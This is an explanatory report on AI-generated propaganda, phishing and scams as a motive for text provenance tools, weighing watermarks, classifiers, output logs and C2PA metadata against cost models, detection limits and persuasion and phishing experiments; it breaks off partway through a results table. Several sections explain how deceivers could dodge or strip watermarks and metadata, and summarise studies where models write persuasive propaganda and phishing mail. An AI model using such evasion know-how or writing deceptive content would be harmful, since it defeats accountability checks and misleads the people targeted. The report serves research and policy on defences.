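# AI-Generated Misinformation and Fraud as a Reason for Text Provenance Tools, and the Evidence on How Much They Help

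## What people fear, and which tools have been proposed

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since about 2019, language models have been able to write prose that many readers think a person wrote. They can draft business letters, but also false news stories, propaganda posts and emails that pretend to come from a bank. Researchers, companies and governments cite the risk of such misuse as one of the main reasons for building provenance tools, which are methods for determining where a text came from. In this report, that means whether a language model wrote it.

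Detecting machine-written text does not necessarily protect people from deception, although the debate often conflates the two. A tool may distinguish machine-written text from human writing almost perfectly and still not reduce deception, because the victim never sees the result or would have believed the lie anyway. The case for provenance tools therefore needs evidence both that they can tell when a machine wrote a text and that knowing this makes people harder to deceive.

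### The chain of claims

People fear that because language models make writing cheaper, those who want to deceive will produce more text. They also fear that this text will be better written, or better tailored to its reader, and that it will therefore deceive more people.

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) examine how language models could change influence operations, which are organised, covert attempts to sway public opinion. Their report grew out of an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts, and they call the task "inherently speculative". They expect cheap text to bring in propagandists who could not previously afford a campaign, let existing ones run bigger campaigns, and help operators who don't know the language or culture of the people they target.

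Two demonstrations support the claim about cost. When Idaho asked for public comments on a change to Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, a medical student submitted comments he had generated with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. Another researcher adapted a freely available model and put more than 30,000 of its posts on the forum 4chan. These cases show that one person with a free model can fill a public channel, but not whether the text changed anybody's mind.

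The later claims are shakier. Making text easier to produce leads to more deception only if writing was what held deceivers back. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, notes that some scholars think disinformation and spam are limited more by the difficulty of reaching readers. Goldstein and colleagues come close to agreeing when they write that the measures most likely to slow machine-written propaganda may be those that work against all propaganda. If they are right, knowing that a machine wrote the text adds little to those measures.

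One of their arguments, though, bears directly on provenance tools and does not depend on whether the text persuades anyone. Investigators have often uncovered campaigns because the operators pasted the same text across many accounts. If operators use a language model to write different text for each account, that clue disappears. On this view, a provenance tool would replace the lost evidence.

### What text contributes to each kind of deception

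Easily produced text helps some kinds of deception more than others. False news is invented stories presented as journalism. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, name two purposes for it, advertising revenue and propaganda. Most of the product is text, but the publisher still needs a plausible website and a way to attract readers.

Influence operations use some long articles and many short comments. When dozens of apparent strangers agree in the comments, they give the impression of a public mood. Each persona needs a believable voice, and Goldstein and colleagues report that some operations have been discovered because a persona used slang that no real member of the community would use. A fluent language model helps make the voice believable, but the operation still has to get the accounts some other way.

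A phishing message impersonates a trusted sender to obtain money, passwords or access. The text only has to get the reader to click or reply, and much of the remaining deception comes from a forged address and a fake login page. A language model can add personal details to each message and remove the clumsy phrasing that used to warn people.

Romance and investment scams depend far more heavily on text. The scammer may spend weeks talking to a victim before asking for money, and this conversation is the main work of the scam. Goldstein and colleagues foresaw propagandists using chatbots to argue with targets one at a time. Similar chatbots would let one scammer keep up many conversations at once. The scammer would still need bank accounts or cryptocurrency to collect the money, and people willing to handle them.

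Fake reviews are the simplest case, since a review is just a few sentences and a rating. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, described how other researchers had already adapted the smallest version of GPT-2 to produce convincing Yelp and Amazon reviews. Reviews are also difficult for provenance tools, because statistical evidence of machine writing builds up with length and a review is too short to contain much of it.

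### How deception became the stated motive

In 2019, Zellers and colleagues wrote that people still produced most online disinformation by hand, and they wanted to study "neural fake news" before it arrived at scale. They built Grover, a model that writes a complete news article from details such as a headline, a date and the name of an outlet. Crowdworkers rated articles for trustworthiness on a three-point scale. Articles from propaganda sites averaged 2.19, and Grover's rewrites of them averaged 2.42. For ordinary news, the human originals scored higher. The paper proposed a detector as the defence, and Grover itself was the best at detecting its own articles, with 92% accuracy against 73% for the best alternative.

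That experiment relied on an assumption that has stayed with the field, that detecting machine-written text amounts to detecting false text. The paper describes a "verifier" whose goal is to classify stories as real or fake, but the verifier actually sorted articles into human-written and machine-written. The two tasks were equivalent in the experiment because every machine-written article was a fabrication. Outside it, the same test would accept lies a propagandist wrote himself and reject an accurate summary written by a machine.

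OpenAI gave similar reasons that year for releasing GPT-2 in stages, with the largest version coming nine months after the smallest. The company worried about fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. Solaiman and colleagues, who wrote OpenAI's account of the release, monitored forums where they expected to see signs of misuse. They found people discussing spam and phishing but no sign that anyone was building the tools, and they acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminals would be harder to observe. They also trained a detector that recognised GPT-2's output with about 95% accuracy, but they did not expect such detectors to be the main defence. They reasoned that once a model could match the full range of human writing, platforms could not identify its text from the content alone. Platforms would then have to monitor how accounts behave, such as how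 fast they produce text, how many share an internet address and how they are connected to each other.

In a November 2022 lecture, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson described a watermark he had been developing at OpenAI, a hidden signal in a model's word choices that would later prove where the text came from. He said it could hinder misuses such as plagiarism, imitating someone's style to incriminate them, and flooding blogs with comments supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He reasoned that most of the misuses he could think of require the culprit to hide the model's involvement, so a tool that exposed it would help against most misuses at once.

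This is the best single argument for provenance tools, but it fits some frauds much better than others. It fits romance scams, where the victim must believe they are talking to a real person, and influence operations that use fake citizens. It fits phishing badly, because a bank's customers expect automated mail and the lie is about who sent the message, not who composed it. It also fits false news stories badly, because they are false whoever wrote them.

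Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) published a full watermark design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, which opens with much the same case. They list the dangers of social engineering (tricking people into handing over access or information), election manipulation through automated accounts, and fake news. Like Srinivasan and Aaronson, they had other motives too, chiefly to address cheating in education and to keep machine-written text out of the data that trains future models.

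Goldstein and colleagues were more guarded in their January 2023 report. They listed cooperation between platforms and AI companies to identify machine-written content as one of many possible measures, endorsed none of them, and warned that existing detectors did not work on texts the length of a typical social media post.

In July 2023, several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government. According to the fact sheet reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, they promised mechanisms such as watermarking so that users know when content is AI-generated, which "reduces the dangers of fraud and deception". But the detailed terms in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) cover only audio and visual content, and so exclude text, the medium of phishing emails and false news stories.

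Fraud gets much less analysis than propaganda in all these documents. It tends to appear as an item in a list, as in the Stanford Mathematics Research Center's *Neurocryptography* (2023), the announcement of a later lecture by Aaronson, which lists it between propaganda and academic cheating. Nobody in this early literature worked out how a watermark would warn a scam victim in time.

### Four tools

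A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's word choices. Models generate text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and at many points several tokens would work almost equally well. The provider's software uses a secret key to favour some of them. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a detector with the key can test whether the favoured tokens appear more often than expected by chance. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. A detector recognises only one provider's watermark, so text that tests negative may still have come from another model. Watermarking also requires the provider to control the software. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model outside the developer's control, and Srinivasan notes that switching off the watermark can then be as simple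 as deleting a few lines of code.

An AI-text classifier uses style and statistics, without a key, to assess whether a text is machine-written. It is usually trained on examples of both human and machine writing. It needs no help from the company whose model wrote the text, so in principle it can also detect the output of open-weight models. But classifiers are prone to error. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy, and Srinivasan, writing in January 2024, described tools that misclassified short texts, non-English texts and even the US Constitution as machine-written. He expected classifiers to become less effective as models wrote more like people.

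The provider can also keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the copies when someone submits a suspicious text. The search has to match meaning as well as exact wording, so that it can still find text that has been lightly edited. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a match leads back to the user who generated the text, and from there to that user's other outputs and perhaps to other fake accounts. Aaronson noted that some texts, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers, are so predictable that a match doesn't show who wrote them. He also raised a privacy problem, because answering queries about what a model has written can expose how other people have been using it. Srinivasan doubts that storing all output indefinitely would be compatible with European data protection law. As before, the method does not cover open-weight models, since the developer never sees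 what they write.

Signed metadata is a record of origin that travels with a file. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that includes Microsoft and Adobe. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, software gathers statements about where a piece of content came from and signs them digitally in a bundle called a manifest, so that anyone can later check whether the record is intact. This suits a newspaper that wants to prove an article is its own. But a deceiver can leave the record out, and its absence will not raise suspicion as long as most honest text has no record either.

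Plain text poses a more basic problem because it contains only characters. An image file or a PDF can also hold a manifest, in data that the viewer does not display. When someone copies a paragraph from a document into a message, the manifest stays with the original file. In its guidance, C2PA therefore lists text as a format that does not support embedding and suggests keeping the manifest in a separate repository.

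C2PA has also devised a way round this, which Constable and Hadley describe in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (2026). Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which are meant to select between forms of a visible character. A byte also has 256 possible values, so a program can write an entire manifest in these invisible characters, and they will stay with the text when it is copied and pasted. Constable and Hadley think the EU's AI Act, which requires machine-made text to be marked, may explain some of the urgency. They object that the scheme breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, but grant that it is unlikely to disturb searching or display. It offers little protection against a deceiver, since the software library in docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text* includes a function for removing the hidden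 record as well as one for adding it.

### Two error rates

Watermark detectors and classifiers give each text a score, and whoever runs them sets the threshold at which a text is flagged. The detection rate is the share of watermarked or machine-written texts that the tool flags. The false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked or human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold generally raises both rates. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, observes that choosing a threshold is partly a moral decision because it determines who bears the consequences of mistakes. In one test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of watermarked passages of about 200 tokens, using a threshold with a theoretical false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

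The 2019 papers report accuracy, which combines the detection rate and the false positive rate into one number. OpenAI tested its detector on equal numbers of human and machine texts. On such a test, 95% accuracy could mean that the detector catches 90% of machine texts and flags no human ones, or that it catches all machine texts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. A social media platform might tolerate missing a tenth of machine-written posts, but it could hardly flag a tenth of what its human users write. Srinivasan considers even a 1% false positive rate too high for many practical uses, including spam filtering and education.

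### From a working tool to less harm

Goldstein and colleagues identify four requirements for an automated influence operation: someone must build a capable model, the propagandist must get access to it, the text must reach an audience, and the audience must believe it. Blocking any one of these stops the operation. A provenance tool, by contrast, helps only if every step between the tool and the reader works, so the losses multiply. Suppose half of all deceptive text came from marked models, and each of the four remaining steps worked in 80% of cases. The tool would then prevent about a fifth of the deception (0.5 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.2), however good the watermark was.

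For a watermark the steps are these:

1. The deceiver uses a marked model. The share of deceptive text for which this is true is the tool's coverage. Deceivers can lower it themselves by moving to an open-weight model, although if the substitute is worse or more expensive the watermark has at least cost them something. A classifier avoids this step, and a log lookup has its own version of it: the deceiver must use a provider that keeps logs.

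2. The mark survives. Aaronson expected his watermark to withstand a few inserted or deleted words and some reordering of sentences. He also said that if another AI paraphrased the text, the signal would be gone.

3. Someone checks. This has to be a person or a system with access to the right detector and to the text itself. Scams often arrive in private messages, and Goldstein and colleagues note that encrypted services such as WhatsApp lie beyond the reach of monitoring by platforms and AI companies.

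4. The checker acts. Customer service bots, parody accounts and automated news bulletins all post machine-written text legitimately, which is why Goldstein and colleagues thought a blanket ban unlikely. A positive result says nothing about whether the text is true or who is behind it, so a platform needs some further ground for removing a post or blocking a sender.

5. The action prevents the deception. A warning has to arrive before the victim sends the money, and the victim has to heed it. If a platform removes a false story, that protects only the people who have not yet read it, and only until the same story comes back from another account.

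## What cost models and probability predict

A provenance tool loses much of its value if deceivers can cheaply avoid it, or if honest people use language models so often that a positive result is weak evidence of deception. Both effects can be estimated. The inputs are uncertain, but the calculations show which ones matter most.

### The cost of a propaganda post

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much a language model would save an organisation that posts propaganda on social media. It covers only the cost of writing short posts of about 40 tokens, and leaves out the cost of running fake accounts and finding an audience.

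Musser first calculated the cost of posts that people write by hand. If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs w/L. From job advertisements and press reports about the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda company, and an organization that appears linked to it, he estimated wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Since he could not know the true values, he drew 10,000 random combinations from ranges like these. The average cost was $0.44 a post.

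A model that writes and posts without supervision is far cheaper. Musser estimated that, at 2023 prices, computing would cost between $0.0006 and $0.024 a post. He doubted that most people running campaigns would leave a model unsupervised, because they care about the quality and consistency of their posts, though those who only want to distract people might.

He thought it more likely that a model would write drafts for a person to review. The cost then depends on two further quantities. One is α, the number of times faster a person can review a draft than write a post. The other is p, the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit. Each draft costs w/(αL) in wages plus a computing cost, IC, and the team needs 1/p drafts on average for every post it publishes. The team is therefore cheaper than a human writer when

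(w/(αL) + IC) × 1/p < w/L

Computing costs so little compared with wages that this comes close to p > 1/α.

Suppose a writer earns $10 an hour and writes 5 posts an hour, so each post costs $2. Reviewing a draft is four times as fast as writing a post, so the same writer can review 20 drafts an hour at $0.50 each. If half the drafts are usable, a post costs about $1. If only one in four is usable, a post costs $2 again, so reviewing saves nothing.

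Musser had no measurements of α for propagandists, so he assumed a range of 2 to 10, which roughly matches results from programmers using AI to complete code. On average, the language model began to save money when only 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. If 75% of drafts were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, or roughly two thirds of its writing costs, although the interval is wide ($430,000 to $9.4 million). Musser estimated from Twitter's data on accounts it had removed that operations linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted more than ten million tweets.

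Model prices have fallen since then. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives a price of $10 per million output tokens for that model, one of the strongest with downloadable parameters. A 40-token post would cost $0.0004, less than the bottom of Musser's range, as long as the model did not write much reasoning first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Lower model prices change Musser's results very little, because wages already made up nearly all the cost. But a model reliable enough to work without a reviewer would cut the cost of a post from tens of cents to a fraction of a cent.

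### Monitoring and the option to leave

Musser then asked what a provider could achieve by watching for misuse and banning the accounts responsible. He assumed that each ban would take up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, worth $6.84 on average. If the propagandist finds 75% of drafts usable and has no other model, each draft would need about a 4% chance of triggering a ban for monitoring to drive them back to human writers. Below about 0.1%, monitoring would hardly affect their costs.

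An open-weight model changes the calculation, because nobody monitors what it writes on the propagandist's own computer. If λ is the chance that a draft triggers a ban and P is the cost of each ban, the propagandist stays with the monitored model only while

Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

Here p₁ is the share of usable drafts from the monitored model and p₂ is the share from the open one. The right-hand side reflects the cost of reviewing the extra drafts that a worse model requires. If the two models are equally good, the right-hand side is zero, and any monitoring gives the propagandist a reason to switch to the open one, ignoring the one-off cost of switching.

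Musser finds that even the best monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts when the open model is 90% as reliable as the monitored one. Elsewhere in the paper he gives a higher average of $740,000, even though the gap in reliability is smaller, with 75% of drafts usable from one model and 70% from the other. That average is hard to reconcile with his formula, which gives roughly $96,000 at average inputs.

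Musser's model does not cover watermarks, which, he points out, make text less valuable to a propagandist but no more expensive to produce. His reasoning still applies if we put a price on the lost value. Suppose a post costs c₁ with a watermarked model and c₂ with an unmarked one, and the watermark costs the deceiver a further d per post through deleted posts and lost accounts. A deceiver who chooses the cheaper option pays the lesser of c₁ + d and c₂. The watermark, however reliable, can therefore raise the deceiver's cost per post by at most c₂ − c₁, the added cost of switching to an unmarked model.

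In the earlier example, a post cost $1.00 when half the drafts were usable. If 45% of an unmarked model's drafts were usable, a post from that model would cost about $1.11, so the watermark could add at most 11 cents. Without an unmarked model, the alternative would be a human writer at $2.00 per post, and the watermark could add as much as $1.00.

Switching also has one-off costs, such as setting up the new model and learning to use it. Musser considers a propagandist who spends $600 adapting an open model until it performs as well as a monitored one. If each draft on the monitored model has a 0.1% chance of leading to a ban, the propagandist recovers the $600 after roughly 130,000 posts. Large operations therefore have the strongest reason to switch, while a small one may not post enough to justify the expense.

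All this assumes that deceivers know about the watermark and compare costs. Musser suspects that many propagandists use whatever is easiest. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, apparently because nobody had checked the output. People this careless are unlikely to change models to avoid a pattern they cannot see. A watermark might well catch them, but searching for the refusal messages would also work.

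### How far behind open-weight models are

How much people lose by switching to unmarked models depends on how much worse those models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and proprietary models by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release.

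Using its own index of capabilities, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by a similar average of four months in the first part of 2026. The gap is wider in some areas, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with private data.

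Even a ten-month gap is probably too short to matter much for propaganda posts. Musser's formula depends on the difference in the share of usable drafts, and a plausible forum comment does not require the best model. In one scenario, he assumed that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, produced usable posts 85% of the time. If that is about right, a propagandist today loses almost nothing by choosing an open-weight model. The gap could matter more in a romance scam, where the model has to stay consistent over weeks of conversation and one mistake might lose the victim.

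Deceivers can also run capable models without a data centre. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year.

### Why machine origin is weak evidence of deceit

Even if deceivers did not switch models, or a classifier could recognise text from any model, the tool would still identify only machine-written text, much of which is honest.

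The following numbers are illustrative. Of a million messages, 1% are fraudulent. A language model wrote half of the fraudulent messages and a fifth of the honest ones. A tool flags 80% of machine-written text and 1% of human text.

Among the 10,000 fraudulent messages, the tool flags 4,000 of the 5,000 that a machine wrote and 50 of the 5,000 that a person wrote. It misses the other 5,950. Among the 990,000 honest messages, it flags 158,400 of the 198,000 that a machine wrote and 7,920 of the 792,000 that a person wrote. In total, it flags 170,370 messages, of which only 4,050, or 2.4%, are fraudulent.

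A more accurate tool would barely help. Even one that made no mistakes would flag all 203,000 machine-written messages, of which 5,000, or 2.5%, would be fraudulent. Because fraudsters in this example are only two and a half times as likely as honest people to use a model, knowing for certain that a message is machine-written multiplies the odds that it is fraudulent by at most 2.5.

The result looks very different with other inputs. The table keeps the same tool and changes the messages.

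| Situation | Fraudulent messages | Machine-written share of fraud | Machine-written share of honest messages | Flagged per million | Fraudulent share of flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1% | 50% | 20% | 170,370 | 2.4% |
| Honest people use models as much as fraudsters | 1% | 50% | 50% | 405,000 | 1.0% |
| Honest people rarely use models | 1% | 50% | 1% | 21,771 | 18.6% |
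| Fraudsters also use models for nearly everything | 1% | 90% | 1% | 24,931 | 28.9% |
| Messages that already look suspicious | 20% | 50% | 20% | 215,400 | 37.6% |
| Fraud is common and honest people rarely use models | 10% | 80% | 2% | 87,420 | 73.4% |

The signal is most useful where people expect a human to be writing and fraud is common. Some dating sites might come close to the last row. Ordinary email is more like the first two rows, and gets closer to the second as more people use models to draft their messages. The tool's errors also matter more when honest machine-written text is rare. In the third row, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to zero would raise the fraudulent share of flagged messages from 18.6% to about 34%.

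A weak signal can still help a filter that uses many others. If a suspicious link or a new sender address has already raised the chance of fraud to 20%, a flag raises it to about 38%, provided the two signals are independent.

Closer study of style is unlikely to separate honest from deceptive machine-written text. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, point out that people write differently when they are trying to deceive, whereas a language model writes in much the same style whatever its user intends. They built two test sets covering legitimate and malicious uses of a model to auto-complete text or help edit it. Style could help identify the source of a text, but it did not distinguish false information from legitimate uses. Watermarks have the same limitation because they also identify only the source.

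Displacement makes the problem worse for watermarks. Suppose all the machine-written text in the starting example came from watermarked models, and most fraudsters then switched to unmarked ones, leaving the watermark on only 10% of fraudulent messages. The tool would flag 890 fraudulent messages and 166,320 honest ones. Of the flagged messages, 0.5% would be fraudulent, half the rate in the whole pool, so a watermark would be slight evidence that the sender was honest.

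### How well any classifier can do

The fraud example assumed that a tool could catch 80% of machine-written text while wrongly flagging only 1% of human text. For a classifier, this depends on how much the two kinds of writing differ. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every possible classifier:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

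AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1.

TV is the total variation distance between machine and human writing. For any set of texts, such as all those that contain a certain phrase, a machine text has some probability of belonging to the set, and so does a human text. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if machines and people produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

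The proof follows from this definition. The texts that a classifier flags at any threshold form a set, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The formula gives the area under the best ROC curve that this limit allows. If TV is 0.2, AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and a classifier with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 21% of machine-written text. Catching 80%, as in the fraud example, would require a TV of at least 0.79 at the same false positive rate.

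Nobody knows the value of TV for real writing, because there are too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models improve. They compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the larger ones came closer to human web text. But to make the estimate feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, which discards most of what distinguishes one text from another. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 only to imitate web text, whereas developers train today's chatbots to answer in a particular manner, which may keep their writing recognisable for longer. Sadasivan and colleagues note that a deceiver could still train a model to imitate a particular group of people.

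The formula is much less of a problem for watermarks, which are designed to increase TV. For someone with the key, watermarked text can be so different from human writing that the limit is close to 1.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but argue that it is too pessimistic in practice, because a checker often has several texts from the same source and small differences add up across them. They show that the distance between collections of machine and human texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, unless machine and human writing are exactly alike. If δ is the total variation distance for a single text, the number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/δ², so halving δ requires about four times as many texts.

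Suppose some feature appears in 55% of a model's posts and 45% of human posts. Judging a single post by this feature gives an AUROC of 0.55, hardly better than guessing. In 100 posts, the feature would appear about 55 times if the model wrote them and about 45 times if a person did, with each count typically varying by 5 either way. Judging by that count raises the AUROC to about 0.92. Chakraborty and colleagues saw the same effect with real text. Giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

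The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents both results, and they are compatible. Which one matters depends on how much text the checker has. A social media account may have hundreds of posts, and a romance scam produces weeks of messages, though perhaps only the victim and the platform can see them. But a phishing email may be the only message its sender ever writes to the recipient.

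The texts must also come from one source. If a person writes half of an account's posts and a model writes the rest, the evidence no longer accumulates in the same way. An operator can also spread the posts over many accounts, leaving little text to examine in each. Posts on the same topic tend to resemble each other, so each new one adds less information. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to related texts like these and find that detection remains possible but takes more text.

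### Proofs about watermarks

A watermark can make detection easy, but *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, an attacker with limited computing power can remove any watermark without seriously damaging the quality of the text.

Other researchers, under different assumptions, have proved that some watermark designs are difficult to erase with a limited number of edits. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues propose a watermark for models that anyone can download. Users could switch off an ordinary watermark in such a model, so Christ and colleagues alter the model's parameters instead, adding a small random number to each of the values that make a particular token more or less likely. The list of random numbers is the key. To test a text, the detector adds up the numbers for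 all the different tokens in it. The total should be close to zero for ordinary text and grows with length for watermarked text, so about 300 tokens are enough to detect the watermark.

"Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models" proves that anyone who changes the model enough to remove the watermark also ruins its writing. The proof assumes that the attacker has limited knowledge of what high-quality text looks like and, for detection from text alone, that the attacker changes only the values that carry the watermark. In experiments with two small models, the strongest attack tested reduced the detection rate to 50% only when the quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100.

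These results are consistent because they concern attackers with different abilities. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) defines a watermark as robust only against a specified family of changes. Calling a watermark "provably robust" therefore means little unless we know what the proof allows the attacker to do.

Christ and colleagues explain that they must limit the attacker's knowledge, because someone who could train a good model would have no need to attack the watermarked one. A deceiver who can download an unmarked model has similarly little need to attack it. Even if every new open-weight model carried an unremovable watermark, the older unmarked ones would remain in circulation. They would eventually become outdated for demanding work, but they might stay good enough for short propaganda posts indefinitely.

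### What calculations of this kind cannot show

The savings Musser estimates apply only to writing, and he notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content. If writing took up a fifth of an operation's budget, cutting that cost by two thirds would reduce the total by only 13%. His model also leaves out improvements in quality, and a propagandist writing in a foreign language might gain more from fluency than from lower costs.

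The model does not extend easily to fraud. A propagandist pays for volume and can rarely measure the effect, but a scammer knows exactly how much each victim has paid. One success may cover the cost of thousands of failed messages. A small change in how many people believe the message then matters far more than the cost of writing it, and measuring that change requires experiments on real readers.

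A cost model also cannot predict what deceivers will do. Musser recalls that analysts in the 2010s expected a wave of Russian deepfakes, which are fabricated images and videos of real people. The technology existed, but for years it played only a minor part in Russian operations. He suggests that ease of use may influence propagandists more than capability does. If so, some of them will keep using a convenient watermarked model long after a cheaper unmarked one is available, and researchers can learn how many only by observing real campaigns.

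## Experiments on whether machine-written lies and scams succeed

Researchers can compare machine-written deception with no message to see whether it works, or with a message written by a person to see how much the model adds. The second comparison matters more for provenance tools, because a deceiver who gave up language models could go back to writing the messages themselves.

### Propaganda and false posts

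Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles from covert campaigns from Iran or Russia and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of the topics and rated their agreement with the main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. As a control, respondents also rated the claims on the other four topics without reading anything about them.

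Among participants who had read nothing about a claim, 24.4% agreed with it. Agreement rose to 47.4% among those who read a real propaganda article and to 43.5% among those who read one written by GPT-3. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles did not contain the intended claim. Excluding them raised agreement for GPT-3 to 45.6%, which was not significantly different from the result for the real propaganda.

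Agreement reached 52.7% when the researchers improved the model's instructions and counted only the most persuasive of the three articles on each topic. But they picked those articles using the same survey results. A propagandist would have to guess in advance which would work best, so 52.7% is probably too high.

A study of false social media posts found a similar result. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Spitale and colleagues asked 697 people in five English-speaking countries to judge whether tweets were true or false. Participants scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3, a small but statistically significant difference.

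Both experiments used models that are now outdated. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes work on later models in which GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants, and Claude 3 Opus's arguments on policy issues were about as persuasive as those written by people.

### Persuasion in conversation

In newer experiments, the model talks with its reader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when given different instructions. Personalising the arguments or using a larger model had smaller effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their statements less accurate. If model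 size matters this little, a propagandist may lose hardly any persuasive power by switching to a smaller open-weight model, which they can also train further.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) is the most demanding comparison with people so far. Researchers ran a four-round elimination tournament over three weeks to find persuasive people, then gave them time to prepare and offered them large cash incentives. Participants rated one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

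This is a fairer test than the one in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) because both sides used text. In that study, some participants chatted with an AI, while others watched a human advocate speak for 30 to 60 seconds, so any difference between the groups could come from the format or the time spent on it.

The effects extend beyond stated opinions to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people whom a model urged to sign real British petitions did so more often than a control group that chatted with the same kind of model about neutral topics such as recycling.

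In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, though later corrections reversed the effect. When participants wrote mock social media posts, conversations that debunked a conspiracy theory improved the posts considerably, while conversations that promoted one had little effect. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every time. Such limits don't require anyone to identify the text afterwards, but they work only where the developer controls the model.

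### Phishing emails

Phishing experiments usually measure the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link in an email. An early one, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), sent 112 participants one of four kinds of phishing email: a generic one, one written by GPT-4, one written by people using a set of rules for persuasive emails, or one that combined GPT-4 with those rules.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on spear phishing, or phishing tailored to the recipient, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They recruited 101 people around universities for what they described as a study of targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned about a quarter of them to receive each of four types of email: a control email, one written by human experts, one that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and one written by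 AI that a person could correct.

Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes a 2025 test that Heiding and journalists conducted with 108 older volunteers. Reporters had several chatbots write dozens of emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Each volunteer received several of the nine.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026), the largest and most recent trial, targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its compulsory security training. Some received a generic email written by a person or a model, while others received one that a model had tailored to them using public information from the web. A security researcher wrote tailored emails to another 100 people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

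| Experiment | People | Control or generic email | Human-written email | Machine-written email | Machine-written with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% | 43–81% |
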